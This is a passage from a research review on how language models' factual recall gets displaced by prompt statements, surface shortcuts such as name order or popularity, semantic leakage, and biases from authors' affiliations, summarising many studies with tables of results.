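Here *a* and *b* are the head's attention scores for the entity and the stated answer, *r* is the strength of retrieval and *c* is the strength of copying. If *a* and *b* are equal, *r* is 3 and *c* is 2, the stored answer wins. Raising *b* by 1 multiplies the right side by about 2.7, so the stated answer wins.

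The second head relies on a head in the first layer to find the stated answer. The first-layer head marks each word with the one before it, and without it the second head can only retrieve the stored fact. When the stated answer overrides the stored fact, each head looks like a context head if tested alone, but removing both also stops the model from retrieving the fact.

Real models show a similar problem. When the prompt included a paragraph supporting the falsehood, Gemma-2b gave the right capital a probability of 0.03. Removing the most helpful head raised this to 0.12 and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing ten raised it only to 0.14.

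Li and colleagues therefore run the model twice. They choose heads whose adjustment does no harm in any of three conditions: no falsehood, one false sentence and a false paragraph. The first run records these heads' outputs, and the second adds scaled copies of them, so adjusting an early head cannot change the signal used to adjust a later one. Gemma-2b's average accuracy over the six relations shows the difference:

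| Method | No false statement | One false sentence | False paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 78.1% | 11.3% | 0.2% |
| Removing memory or context heads | 61.2% | 41.1% | 42.4% |
| Running twice | 79.1% | 75.3% | 73.4% |

Accuracy recovered almost to its original level, which is strong evidence that the model still stored the correct facts when the false prompts overrode them. The heads were selected using only four examples about capitals, but adjusting them also worked for facts about athletes and companies. However, the adjustment favors memory whether or not the prompt is true, so it would presumably also make the model ignore a correct update.

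Other researchers steer the whole residual stream instead of individual heads. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) identified a single direction in one layer that controls whether a model follows the prompt or its memory. The direction came from a fine-tuned model but also worked in other versions from the same family.

Shih and colleagues found that such directions can still depend on the kind of question. They looked for directions in Qwen2.5-7B that separate confident claims from rumors, then swapped the model's values along those directions between the two kinds of prompt. On questions about what objects are made of, swapping along directions learned from similar questions removed 57% of the difference between how often the model's answers followed confident claims and how often they followed rumors. The same swap with directions learned from questions about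 colors removed only 9%.

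## The Danube and the Nile: when a model knows the fact but uses a shortcut

A model can also go wrong when the prompt contains no false statements or rival answers. Features of the question itself, such as the sound of a name or the order of two rivers, can suggest an answer, and a model may rely on them even if it has stored the facts it needs. Such shortcuts often lead to the right answer, so a model can score well while using them.

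### Guessing from a name

An early demonstration used BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in blanks in sentences. When asked for a person's native language, BERT often seemed to base its answer on the name. In *E-BERT*, Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) found that it correctly gave "French" for the French actor Jean Marais, but "Italian" for Daniel Ceccaldi and "Albanian" for Orane Demazis, who were also French-speaking actors.

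The questions came from LAMA, a benchmark of fill-in-the-blank facts. To measure how much of BERT's score depended on helpful names, Poerner and colleagues removed questions in two steps and called the remaining set LAMA-UHN, for "unhelpful names". They first deleted every question whose answer appears in the entity's name, such as "Fiat Multipla is produced by". This step removed 12% of all questions and 81% of those about manufacturers.

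The second step dealt with people's names. The researchers asked BERT to complete "Jean is a common name in the following language", then did the same for "Marais". If "French" was among the top three answers for either name, they deleted the question about Jean Marais's native language. This filter removed 58% of the questions about native languages and 56% of those about nationality.

| Model | All questions | Answer not in the name | LAMA-UHN |
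|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, base size | 29.2% | 22.3% | 20.2% |
| BERT, large size | 30.6% | 24.6% | 23.0% |
| BERT base, names replaced by entity vectors | 29.1% | 29.2% | 28.2% |

Most of the drop came from the first step. The filter for personal names applied to only seven relations, so it had less effect on the average across all relations. It could also delete facts that BERT had stored, since a French-sounding name doesn't prevent a model from learning that someone speaks French.

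In the last row, a vector trained separately on Wikipedia replaces each name. With these vectors, BERT answered "French" for both Ceccaldi and Demazis. The vectors may have supplied facts that BERT lacked, though, so the experiment shows that BERT guessed from names but not that the names overrode facts it knew.

### Recall, heuristic or guess

Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, developed these filters into a way to sort answers by how a model reached them. They worked with GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B. An answer counts as confident if it is among the model's top three for at least five wordings of the question, and as a guess if it appears for only one. The researchers check whether a surface cue could have produced each confident answer. The answer may overlap with the entity's name, the name may suggest the answer, or the model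 may give the same answer when "he", "she" or "it" replaces the name.

| Type | Prompt | GPT-2 XL's answer | Reason for the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" | Singapore | Correct and confident, with no cue found |
| Heuristic | "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of" | Japan | An invented person with a Japanese-sounding name |
| Heuristic | "Balo Windhair has a citizenship of" | Canada | An invented person; the wording alone suggests "Canada" |
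| Guess | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in" | Russia | Appears for only one wording (the right answer is Berlin) |

The heuristic examples use invented entities because a model cannot have stored anything about them. For the exact recall examples, Saynova and colleagues also required the entity's Wikipedia page to be viewed often enough that the model had probably learned the fact.

They then applied the filters to the 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, which researchers have often used to study factual recall. A surface cue could have produced 510 of the answers, and only about 478 looked like exact recall. The filters show only that a shortcut was available, so the model may still have recalled some of the 510.

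The types also differed inside the model. Blocking the final position's attention to the entity's name reduced the answer's probability by about 80% for exact recall and 40% for guesses, but had little effect on heuristic answers. Middle MLP layers at the name's last token were clearly important only for exact recall. When the researchers mixed the three types in roughly equal parts, the average still showed the exact recall pattern, although two thirds of the examples did not show it on their own. The three-stage account of recall may therefore fit fewer correct answers than an average suggests.

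The heuristic examples in this comparison all involve invented names, while the exact-recall examples all involve fairly well-known ones. Some of the internal difference may therefore reflect how familiar the name is, not whether the model used a shortcut.

### Choices that contradict the model's own numbers

In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested what models know separately from whether they use it. They studied ten open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Llama, OLMo, Qwen and Mistral families. The tests covered ten attributes, including river length, building height and city population, with up to 1,000 entities for each.

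A model first estimates the length of each river in a separate prompt. Another prompt then asks which is longer, the Danube or the Nile. If the model's estimates are 2,900 km and 6,600 km, choosing the Danube contradicts them. The estimates don't have to be exact, as long as they put the rivers in the right order. Lehmann and colleagues asked each comparison in six wordings, three of which asked for the smaller entity, and with the names in both orders. They compared three measures:

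- *numerical accuracy*: how often the model's estimates rank the two entities correctly
- *pairwise accuracy*: how often the model chooses the right entity
- *internal consistency*: how often its choice agrees with its estimates

Numerical accuracy was substantially higher than pairwise accuracy, so the models would have chosen the right entity more often by comparing their own estimates. The smallest models chose barely better than chance. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B had higher numerical accuracy than some much larger models but chose the right entity less often, and missing knowledge cannot explain this difference.

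The scoring may exaggerate the gap somewhat. When a response contained several numbers, Lehmann and colleagues used the one closest to the truth. They also discarded comparisons without a usable answer, an average of 11.4% for Llama-3.1-8B.

### Order, fame and association

Lehmann and colleagues tested three surface cues that might explain the contradictory choices: the order of the names, popularity (measured by page views), and association. They estimated association with word vectors, which reflect how words occur together in text. The Colonius, a tower in Cologne, is 266 metres high and the Red Fort in Delhi only 33, but the Red Fort's vector is closer to words such as "tallest".

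Some of these cues are informative. The more popular river was the longer one in 61% of pairs, and the more popular country had the larger population in 68%. The more popular chemical element had the higher atomic number in only 24% of pairs, because light elements such as oxygen are better known.

To separate the cues from one another and from the model's knowledge, the researchers built a balanced subset of the comparisons. Each cue, and the model's own estimates, favored the right answer in half of the cases, in every combination. They then calculated a risk ratio for each:

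*risk ratio = accuracy when the cue favors the right answer / accuracy when it favors the wrong one*

A ratio of 1 means the cue has no effect. The ratio for order reached almost 2 in Qwen3-1.7B, which was nearly twice as likely to be right when the correct entity was in the position the model preferred. The ratios were about 1.1 to 1.25 for popularity and about 1.05 to 1.15 for association. The ratio for the models' own estimates rose to around 1.5 in the largest models, but it was lower than the ratio for order in most of the small and medium-sized models.

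Order is the clearest shortcut of the three, since the position of a river's name is unrelated to the river's length, while popularity is at least weak evidence. Models may also rely on popularity more when comparing entities than when giving a number. According to *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026), when OLMo models judged how popular entities were, their pairwise choices matched the entities' frequency in the training text better than their numerical scores did.

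Lehmann and colleagues next tried to predict each model's choices from the cues alone, using logistic regression:

*probability of choosing the first entity = σ(a + b × popularity + c × association)*

Popularity is 1 if the first entity is more popular and 0 otherwise, and association works the same way. The constant *a* captures any preference for the first or second position. The formula includes neither the true values nor the model's estimates, yet for the smallest models it predicted choices better than assuming that they always follow their own estimates. For larger models, the estimates predicted choices better than the formula.

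The formula's accuracy was still modest. It predicted 59% of Llama-3.2-1B's choices and 70% of OLMo2-7B's, where guessing would get about half. It did about as well on Qwen3-32B (65%) as on Qwen3-8B (66%), perhaps because a model that chooses correctly will often agree with informative cues.

Every comparison names one entity first, so the order cue cannot be removed. The closest substitute is to swap the names. Lehmann and colleagues did this for choices that had agreed with both the estimates and the formula. In almost every model, about 30% of these choices stayed with the same entity when the formula predicted a switch, so order had not decided them. Many choices by small and medium-sized models did switch. If a model's estimates rank the rivers correctly but swapping the names makes it choose the wrong one, the result is close to displacement.

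### Why larger models choose better

According to Lehmann and colleagues, the largest models follow their estimates more when these are reliable. The researchers compared choices that agreed only with the estimates with choices that agreed only with the cues. In 32-billion-parameter models, the gap between the two estimates was larger when the model followed its estimates, by about 0.79 times the typical spread within each group. In 1-billion-parameter models, the difference was only about 0.04 times that spread. Large models were also more likely to follow the cues when their estimates were inaccurate or varied with the wording of the question.

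According to the paper's abstract, models with 7 to 8 billion parameters show no such selectivity, but the introduction makes this claim only about the smallest models, so it is unclear at what model size the selectivity begins.

Lehmann and colleagues describe the pattern as a strategic choice between knowledge and heuristics. The additive account of the Colosseum is a simpler explanation. If the estimates and the cues both contribute to the logits, a difference in length will outweigh the order of the names only if it is large, and the model doesn't have to choose a strategy. Lehmann and colleagues looked only at outputs, so their results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

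Step-by-step reasoning raised pairwise accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points in all three Qwen3 models tested, and internal consistency by nearly as much. With it, the effects of all three cues became negligible in the 8B and 32B models, but order still mattered in the 1.7B model.

Reasoning did not make the model's choices fully consistent with its estimates, partly because the model can produce different numbers when it reasons. When asked for the lengths separately, Qwen3-32B estimated 120 km for the Breg, a headstream of the Danube, and 76 km for the Krka. When it reasoned about which was shorter, it suggested about 30 km for the Breg and 70 km for the Krka, and chose the Breg. That choice contradicted its earlier estimates but was correct, since the Breg is 49 km long and the Krka is 73 km. In other cases, the model appeared to choose an answer first and then produce numbers to support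 it.

### Similar scientists and newer models

In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) found a similar failure in more capable models. Each of their 2,925 questions describes a scientist in terms that fit two people, then adds a fact that rules one of them out. The model must choose between the two names. Separate questions test whether it knows how that fact applies to each person. The table shows how often each model chose the wrong name, first overall and then when it had answered both separate questions correctly.

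| Model | Less reasoning: all questions | Less reasoning: both facts known | More reasoning: all questions | More reasoning: both facts known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 19.0% | 6.2% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% | 34.5% | 10.6% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 2.0% | 3.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 7.9% | 10.3% | 6.2% |

Missing knowledge explains only some of these errors. Supplying both scientists' profiles reduced the error rate to at most 3.4%, and to zero in six of the eight settings, so the comparison itself was not too hard. The models seem to have trouble recalling facts and comparing them in the same step. More reasoning reduced this problem considerably for Claude and DeepSeek. However, the separate questions tested each fact only once, and Gemini's low error rates may partly reflect its role in writing the questions.

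All the models made fewer mistakes when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, so fame does not explain these errors. For GPT-5.2 with more reasoning, the error rate was 8.2% in those cases and 13.5% in the others. Models probably store more facts about famous people, which makes those people easier to rule out. Hu and colleagues suspect that associations with particular awards, institutions or fields cause the errors, but they did not measure these associations.

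A result from Abdallah and colleagues seems to support a larger role for fame. Across 22 models, about 29% of the errors made when the wrong options were popular were on questions the same model answered correctly when those options were less popular. But the popular options did not lower the overall scores of Llama, Qwen and Gemma on the multi-step questions, so at least as many of their answers there must have changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

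### Facts reached through a story

A question can also make a fact harder to retrieve without suggesting a wrong answer. Liu, Xiong and Schütze (2026), in *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models*, replaced direct questions about a country's capital with short stories. In one, a traveller arrives in Germany and heads to its political capital, and the model must name the city. They tested 1,742 facts in five languages on nine Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with up to 12 billion parameters.

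Accuracy usually fell, by very different amounts. On capitals in English, it dropped from 92.6% to 80.4% for Gemma 3 12B and from 92.0% to 89.9% for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama missed 13 capitals that it had named when asked directly, but its overall scores imply that it also got about six right that it had previously missed, so some of these changes may be ordinary variation. The scoring accepted only responses that began with the right answer, so a correct answer phrased differently could also have been marked wrong. Accuracy on questions about continents fell little or not at all in English.

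Liu and colleagues also varied the traveller's name. In the English stories, replacing common English names with Arabic, Japanese, Korean or Chinese ones changed each model's overall accuracy by at most about 1 percentage point. Replacing invented names with real ones in each of the five languages had mixed effects.

This finding does not necessarily reverse the BERT result, because the names play different roles. In the BERT example, the question is about Jean Marais, and his name is weak evidence of his language. The traveller's name has no bearing on the capital of Germany, so a model should ignore it. Newer models can still infer a good deal from a name. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026), for example, predicts a person's nationality by having language models recall famous people with the same name. The traveller experiment did not test whether newer models would still call Daniel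 Ceccaldi an Italian speaker.

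## Koalas and flower shops: associations that spread to the wrong person

In the stories about capitals, the traveller's name was irrelevant and barely changed how often models named the right city. Irrelevant details seem to matter more when a question has no single right answer. Given "He likes yellow. He works as a", GPT-4o answered "school bus driver". Given "He likes koalas. His favorite food is", it answered "eucalyptus leaves", which koalas eat but people do not.

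In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) call this *semantic leakage*, meaning that a concept in the prompt shifts the answer towards related things without good reason. It is closer to the way "France" made "French" more likely than to the higher probability that models give to words already in the prompt, because "eucalyptus" does not appear in the prompt.

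### Measuring leakage

Gonen and colleagues wrote 109 prompts and paired each with a control that leaves out the suspect concept, such as "His favorite food is". They then used standard measures of similarity in meaning to check which of the two answers was closer to the concept:

*score = 1 if similarity(concept, test answer) > similarity(concept, control answer), 0 if it is lower, 0.5 if they are equal*

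*Leak-Rate = average score, as a percentage*

A concept with no influence gives a Leak-Rate of about 50%. A rate of 75% could therefore arise if only half of the answers leaked and the rest fell on either side by chance.

The 13 models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 with 7 to 70 billion parameters. All of them leaked, at rates of 66.8% to 78.1% on a similarity measure called BERTScore. The instruction-tuned Llama models leaked more than the base models, although the difference for the 13B model was not statistically significant.

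| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 66.8% | 72.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 70.4% | 71.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 71.9% | 75.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.6% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 71.6% | 76.3% |

Gonen and colleagues suspect that tuning rewards specific, informative answers over generic ones, but they did not test this. On Liu and Chu's factual questions, a sentence about another entity reduced accuracy less in the tuned models than in the base ones, so a higher Leak-Rate does not imply that tuned models lose more facts.

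In *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage*, Smilga (2025) tested Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and found that the measure wrongly counts plain repetition as leakage. After a prompt about a cake with tangerine orange icing, the 3B model described the candles as "tangerine orange". On the original 109 prompts, this model had the highest Leak-Rate of the four models by BERTScore (83.0%) and the lowest by another similarity measure (73.9%). The smallest model generally leaked less than the others, but it also tended to write the same continuation whatever color the prompt mentioned. A low Leak-Rate can therefore mean that a model isn't using the context at all.

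Human judgments give some support to the automatic measures. Two people who did not know the study's purpose compared answers from the tuned Llama 3 70B. Their choices gave a Leak-Rate of 66.7%, compared with 71.2% to 77.3% for the automatic measures. The human figure may be lower partly because the judges could choose "neither".

Single examples are less dependable than the averages. In *Semantic leakage*, Wood could not get "bus driver" from GPT-4o or GPT-3.5. But when he changed the color to green, GPT-3.5's five most probable next tokens included two that presumably begin "gardener" and "landscaper", at 7.2% and 3.0%. Neither was in the top five for yellow or blue.

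### Henry's koalas and Michael's dinner

One explanation for leakage is that the model builds a profile of the person. Someone who likes yellow might enjoy driving a yellow bus, so the answer is a far-fetched inference about the right person. The other explanation is that any concept in the prompt steers the text, regardless of whom it describes, so a detail about one person can change what the model writes about another.

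The original examples could not separate the two. Llama 2 7B-chat completed "John likes tigers. John's father is working as" with "a tiger in a zoo", but fathers and sons often do share interests. Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, wrote 246 concept prompts in three versions:

- "He likes koalas. His favorite food is"
- "Henry likes koalas. Henry's favorite food is"
- "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is"

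The nine models tested were Gemini 2.5 Flash and the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. On sentence completions, every model's Leak-Rate stayed well above 50% in the third version, where the koalas belong to Henry and the question is about Michael. Four of the nine had a higher Leak-Rate in that version than when both sentences were about the same person, which is roughly what one would expect if it made no difference whose koalas they were.

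Chen and colleagues conclude that profile-building cannot explain leakage, meaning that a model does not need a profile of Michael to give him koala food. The experiment does not rule out that profiles add to the effect in other prompts, and a text that moves straight from Henry to Michael may suggest that they have something in common.

Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect with pronouns in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*. They asked several open models to choose "he" or "she" for a mechanic who calls a customer about a repair, after adding a sentence in which a pronoun reveals the customer's gender. The customer's gender is irrelevant to the mechanic's, yet the customer's pronoun became the best predictor of the mechanic's pronoun among the features they measured. The added sentence also weakened or eliminated the correlation between the models'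 choices and occupational stereotypes. In 19% to 52% of cases, depending on the model, simple repetition of the customer's pronoun could not explain its influence.

Models can still tell people apart. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters, each of which implied a trait such as "brave" or "patient". They trained classifiers to read the traits from the residual stream at the end of each sentence. Sentences about the second character carried both that character's trait and the first character's, but in largely separate directions, which they call the current-entity and prior-entity slots. The model used the prior-entity slot to work out the order of the characters and whether neighbouring characters had conflicting traits, but not to answer direct questions such as who in the story is tall.

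While a model writes about Michael, Henry's traits may still be present in the vector, correctly labelled as someone else's. It is unknown whether leakage draws on that slot. Attention heads could also copy directly from "koalas", as the heads that cause entrainment seem to do with other words.

### Walking past the shop

In their second experiment, Chen and colleagues tested whether gender stereotypes spread in the same way. They collected 124 concepts with a stereotyped gender, such as cosmetics stores, woodworking and nursing, and used each in two kinds of sentence. The direct condition used sentences like "Someone shopped at a flower shop", and the indirect condition used sentences like "Someone walked past a flower shop". The control for the indirect condition was "Someone was walking down the street". The model then had to give the person's likely gender.

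The nine models together answered "female" 14.2% of the time with the control sentence and 34.8% of the time when the person walked past a flower shop or encountered some other female-associated concept. Across all 124 concepts, the indirect sentences shifted answers towards the stereotype 73% as much as the direct ones did.

For the four base models, Chen and colleagues also measured the shift in the probabilities of the next word, before any question about gender:

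*shift = log [P(female words) / P(male words)] with the concept − the same quantity with the control*

They reversed the sign for male-associated concepts, so that a positive shift always means a move towards the stereotype.

| Base model | Shift when the concept is only nearby | Shift when the person engages with it | First as a share of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.79 | 0.85 | 92% |
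| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.67 | 0.76 | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 0.93 | 78% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.71 | 63% |
| Average of the four | 0.66 | 0.81 | 81% |

A shift of 0.66 multiplies the odds of the stereotyped gender by about 1.9. If the odds started even, that gender's probability would rise from 50% to 66%, or to 69% with the direct sentence.

Chen and colleagues treat even the direct sentences as uninformative about gender, but more women than men shop at cosmetics stores, so there is some reason for a model to lean towards "female" there. Walking past the store is hardly evidence of gender. The shift towards "female" should therefore be much smaller in the indirect condition, but in these models it was not.

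Some of the indirect sentences give more evidence of the person's gender than that one, though. "Someone mentioned a friend working as a nurse" is weak evidence, because people's friends are often of their own gender. Seeing an online ad for a cosmetics store is too, because advertisers choose who sees it. The averages also hide that female-associated concepts moved the base models about twice as far as male-associated ones in the indirect condition. Part of this difference is unrelated to stereotypes, since gender-neutral concepts such as a coffee shop also moved every base model slightly towards female words.

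Attribution does make some difference, at least in how a small model represents its user. The blog post *What gives you away* describes tests on Llama-3.2-3B with a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads an attribute from a model's internal vectors. In a follow-up comment, the blogger reports that the user scored as more male on the probe with "My husband and I" than with "My wife and I", as if the model had applied the husband's gender to the user. But with "I have a husband", the user scored as female, the sensible inference.

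### Nothing stored to displace

Henry, Michael and the person outside the flower shop are invented, so a model has no stored facts about them for a leaked association to override. In the Colosseum example, a cue had to overcome stored knowledge that favored "Italy". No stored knowledge favors a particular food for Michael, so even a weak association can decide the answer. Leak-Rates therefore don't measure how often a stray detail would override a fact about a real person, whose affiliations a model may well have stored.

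Experiments in which the prompt supplies the fact are somewhat closer to displacement. Kumar and colleagues describe work by Gautam and colleagues (2024), who tested whether models could reuse a pronoun that the text had already given to a person. Adding a single sentence about somebody else made accuracy drop sharply.

In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) simulated users who state their age, gender, race or social class and then chat for six rounds about foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits. In one condition, these topics were stereotypical of a different group from the one the user had stated. The researchers used probes on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B to read which group each model assigned to the user.

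The effect was strongest in Gemma. For non-binary users, white users and users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, the probes detected the stereotyped group in 56% to 74% of cases and the stated group in only 24% to 39%. In Llama, the probes detected the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. Stereotypes don't explain all of these errors, because the models' representations of some users also became less accurate during neutral conversations. By the end of those conversations, another internal measure still favored the stated gender in only 69% of cases for Gemma.

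The replies changed much less. When users asked directly, "What is my gender?", the models rarely named the stereotyped group. They mentioned it more often when the request was indirect, such as asking for books about people of the user's background. In Gemma, mentions of the stereotyped gender rose by 7.8 to 26.3 percentage points.

Neplenbroek and colleagues largely reversed the internal shift by adding the probe's direction for the stated group to the model's vectors. The model then assigned the highest probability to that group in more than 77% of conversations. The repair is useful, but it is poor evidence that the model still stored the right answer, because the researchers added that answer themselves.

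These experiments also show that models build something like a profile of the user, although leakage does not require one. In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues found directions in the residual stream of several open chatbots that correspond to the user's gender, age, education and social class.

### Newer models and their stereotypes

Leakage persists in newer models. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave each model a secret word, told it not to mention or hint at the word, and asked for a short story. A second copy of the model then read two stories and tried to pick the one written with a given secret word. It was right 78% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6, 79% for Llama 4 Maverick and 42% for GPT-5.4, where guessing would give 50%. No story contained its secret word, but one written with "lighthouse" as the secret had a spiral staircase and a great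 lens.

Opus's short jokes did not leak the secret words. For 11 of the 15 words, it told the same joke about atoms. A secret can influence any of the many choices made in writing a story, but a stock joke involves almost no choices. Well-known facts might resist leakage for a similar reason, although Holtzman and West did not test them.

Stereotypes also appear in the fiction that models write. Giskard's *StereoTales*, an analysis of more than 650,000 stories by 23 models in ten languages, found over 1,500 significant associations between characters' attributes, many of them common to all the models.

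In 2026 a blogger ran a more informal test on GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5, to see whether such associations affect how models treat people. When the models invented characters, they mostly made surgeons and engineers men and nurses women. A character called José earned about $42,000 and one called Wei about $111,000. But when users with these names asked for help with a budget, the models assumed an income of $4,000 a month for each. Their medical advice didn't visibly differ by name either. In all 40 replies about chest symptoms, the models told the user to take the symptoms seriously and get evaluated.

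The blogger also wrote two longer conversations that hinted at social class. One user mentioned Aspen and boarding school, and the other mentioned double shifts and trouble heating an apartment. Gemini recommended nearly the same salary to both ($147,500 and $145,000), but when asked at the end to estimate their incomes, it put the first user's at $800,000 to $1 million and the second's at about $85,000. Gemini may have inferred these incomes only when asked, after it had already given the salary advice.

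Requests about taste gave different results. Users who included an emoji and exclamation marks when asking for a book were more likely to get romance, and those who asked bluntly were more likely to get science fiction. The blogger guesses that post-training has left the associations in place but restricts their use where it would look like discrimination. The results fit that guess, but the samples were small, and a cheerful message might call for a lighter book regardless of who wrote it.

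*ImplicitBBQ* (2026) gives a reason not to rely too much on such restraint. It includes questions about people from different social groups that the text doesn't give enough information to answer, so the model should abstain. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite correctly abstained on 97% of these when the text named the groups, but on only 76% when the text hinted at them through typical characteristics. Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5-mini lost even more accuracy. All three models are smaller than the ones the blogger tested.

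## Journals, employers and parties: how affiliation affects what is said about a person

A person's employer, journal or political party is often relevant to what that person thinks or can do, so its influence on a model is harder to assess than that of an irrelevant detail, such as Henry's koalas in the example about Michael's dinner. Members of a group also differ from one another, so a model that relies only on affiliation will get some of them wrong.

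How much weight an affiliation deserves depends on the task. An editor who asks a model to judge a manuscript wants an opinion of the text. Someone who asks where an obscure candidate probably stands on taxes wants an inference, and the candidate's party may be the best evidence available. Someone who asks what a well-known economist has said about taxes wants a recorded fact, and if the model has stored it, the economist's employer should hardly matter. Displacement can occur only when the model has stored such a fact, but most of the experiments concern judgment and inference.

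### The same work under different names

In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini act as both editor and reviewer for ten papers from *PNAS*, a leading scientific journal. They replaced the real authors with 40 invented names and paired each name in turn with Harvard, Stanford and two little-known public universities in the same states. GPT-4o-mini gave 402,500 responses in all.

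With the authors' names removed, GPT-4o-mini still identified who wrote six of the ten papers, probably because the titles had circulated earlier in preprints and the press. The researchers had to alter titles and abstracts until the model could no longer identify the writers.

A low-prestige university lowered the editor's quality score by about 1.0% and the reviewer's by 0.6%. It also raised the share of reviews that recommended rejection from 6.7% to 7.2%, a barely statistically significant difference. The editor's penalty appeared in all three broad fields, ranging from 0.5% in the physical sciences to 1.7% in the social sciences. The gender gap in the reviewer's rejections was 1.6 percentage points less favorable to women at the low-prestige universities than at Harvard and Stanford.

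Showing any author had a larger effect on rejections, lowering them by 1.7 points compared with anonymous papers. By these estimates, an author from a little-known university still did better than an anonymous one. Howell and colleagues recommend hiding authors' identities. This would remove the gap between universities but, in this model, might also make reviews harsher overall.

The researchers call the prestige penalty a bias because the text was identical, so the university provided no further evidence of its quality. This reasoning is convincing for the writing and the argument. However, a reviewer cannot see how carefully a laboratory collected its data, and might treat the university as weak evidence of that. Nothing available to the model indicated that the researchers had assigned universities at random.

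Ratings can also understate a model's bias. Howell and colleagues describe an audit of nine models in which some biases were faint in the ratings but clearer in the probabilities the models gave to each possible rating.

A journal's name can matter much more than a university's. In *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*, Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B to score candidates from 0 to 10 in 30 scenarios, including scholarships, research jobs and business loans. Within each scenario, the candidates differed only in their names, where they had studied and which journal had published them.

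| Candidate's university | *Nature* | Little-known journal | Gain from *Nature* |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | 7.97 | 6.22 | 1.75 |
| University of Guayaquil, Ecuador | 7.82 | 5.69 | 2.13 |
| MIT's advantage | 0.15 | 0.53 | |

On average, the journal changed the score by 1.94 points and the university changed it by 0.34. The journal's effect ranged from 0.88 points for Llama to 2.94 for Claude.

This comparison does not isolate unfair bias, because *Nature* is very selective and an article there is evidence of a candidate's ability. The other journal was *Neutrosophic Computing and Machine Learning*, which Leyva-Vázquez edits, and its title suggests an unusual specialty as well as low prestige. MIT's advantage nearly disappeared among candidates with a *Nature* article. This may be because a university counts for less once a model has stronger evidence, but the scores of MIT candidates also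 had less room to rise.

In another of their experiments, a prestigious university raised scores for business loans by 0.28 points. This effect is harder to justify, because where people studied is weak evidence of whether they will repay. In a further experiment, candidates' names suggesting English, Latin American or Arabic origins made no significant difference. A fairness test that varies only names could therefore miss the effect of institutions.

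### When the author's country sets the expected opinion

*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025), like the peer-review audit, kept the text the same and changed its supposed author. The study used OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral to write 4,800 statements on 24 contested topics. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement ten times, once with no source and once with each of nine supposed authors, for a total of 192,000 ratings.

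When no source was given, average agreement between each pair of models was above 90%. When the prompt attributed the statements to "a person from China", all four models agreed less. DeepSeek's agreement fell by 6.2 points overall and by 24.4 on international politics, where Grok 2's fell by 14.2 and o3-mini's by 2.6. But DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements about the war in Gaza when they were attributed to someone from China, so a uniform penalty for Chinese authors cannot explain the results.

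A model may also be judging whether a statement is typical of its author instead of judging the statement itself. DeepSeek gave a statement in favor of Taiwan's independence a score of 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its written reasoning included the expectation that a Chinese person would support Beijing's position that Taiwan is part of China. This supports the explanation only if the written reasoning reflects what caused the score, which is not always the case.

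### From a party to a position

A trait can come to stand for a group even if most members lack it, provided it is much rarer elsewhere. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, give the example of red hair, which about 10% of people of Irish descent have, compared with less than 2% of people worldwide. They measure how representative a trait is by dividing its frequency in one group by its frequency in another:

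*representativeness = P(trait | group) / P(trait | comparison group)*

To find out whether language models exaggerate in this way, they used ten questions from a long-running US election survey, most of them with answers on a scale from 1 to 7. Republicans and Democrats had stated their own positions, and respondents had also estimated where each party stood. Jeoung and colleagues put this second question to six models and calculated how far the answers exaggerated the difference between the parties:

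*predicted position = party's average + γ × (party's average − other party's average)*

If γ is 0, there is no exaggeration. The last column below shows the position each value of γ would imply for Republicans if the true averages were 4.5 for Republicans and 3.5 for Democrats.

| Source of the prediction | Average γ | Predicted Republican position |
|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents | 0.44 | 4.94 |
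| Llama 3 8B | 0.59 | 5.09 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 5.26 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.86 | 5.36 |
| GPT-4 | 0.89 | 5.39 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.66 | 6.16 |
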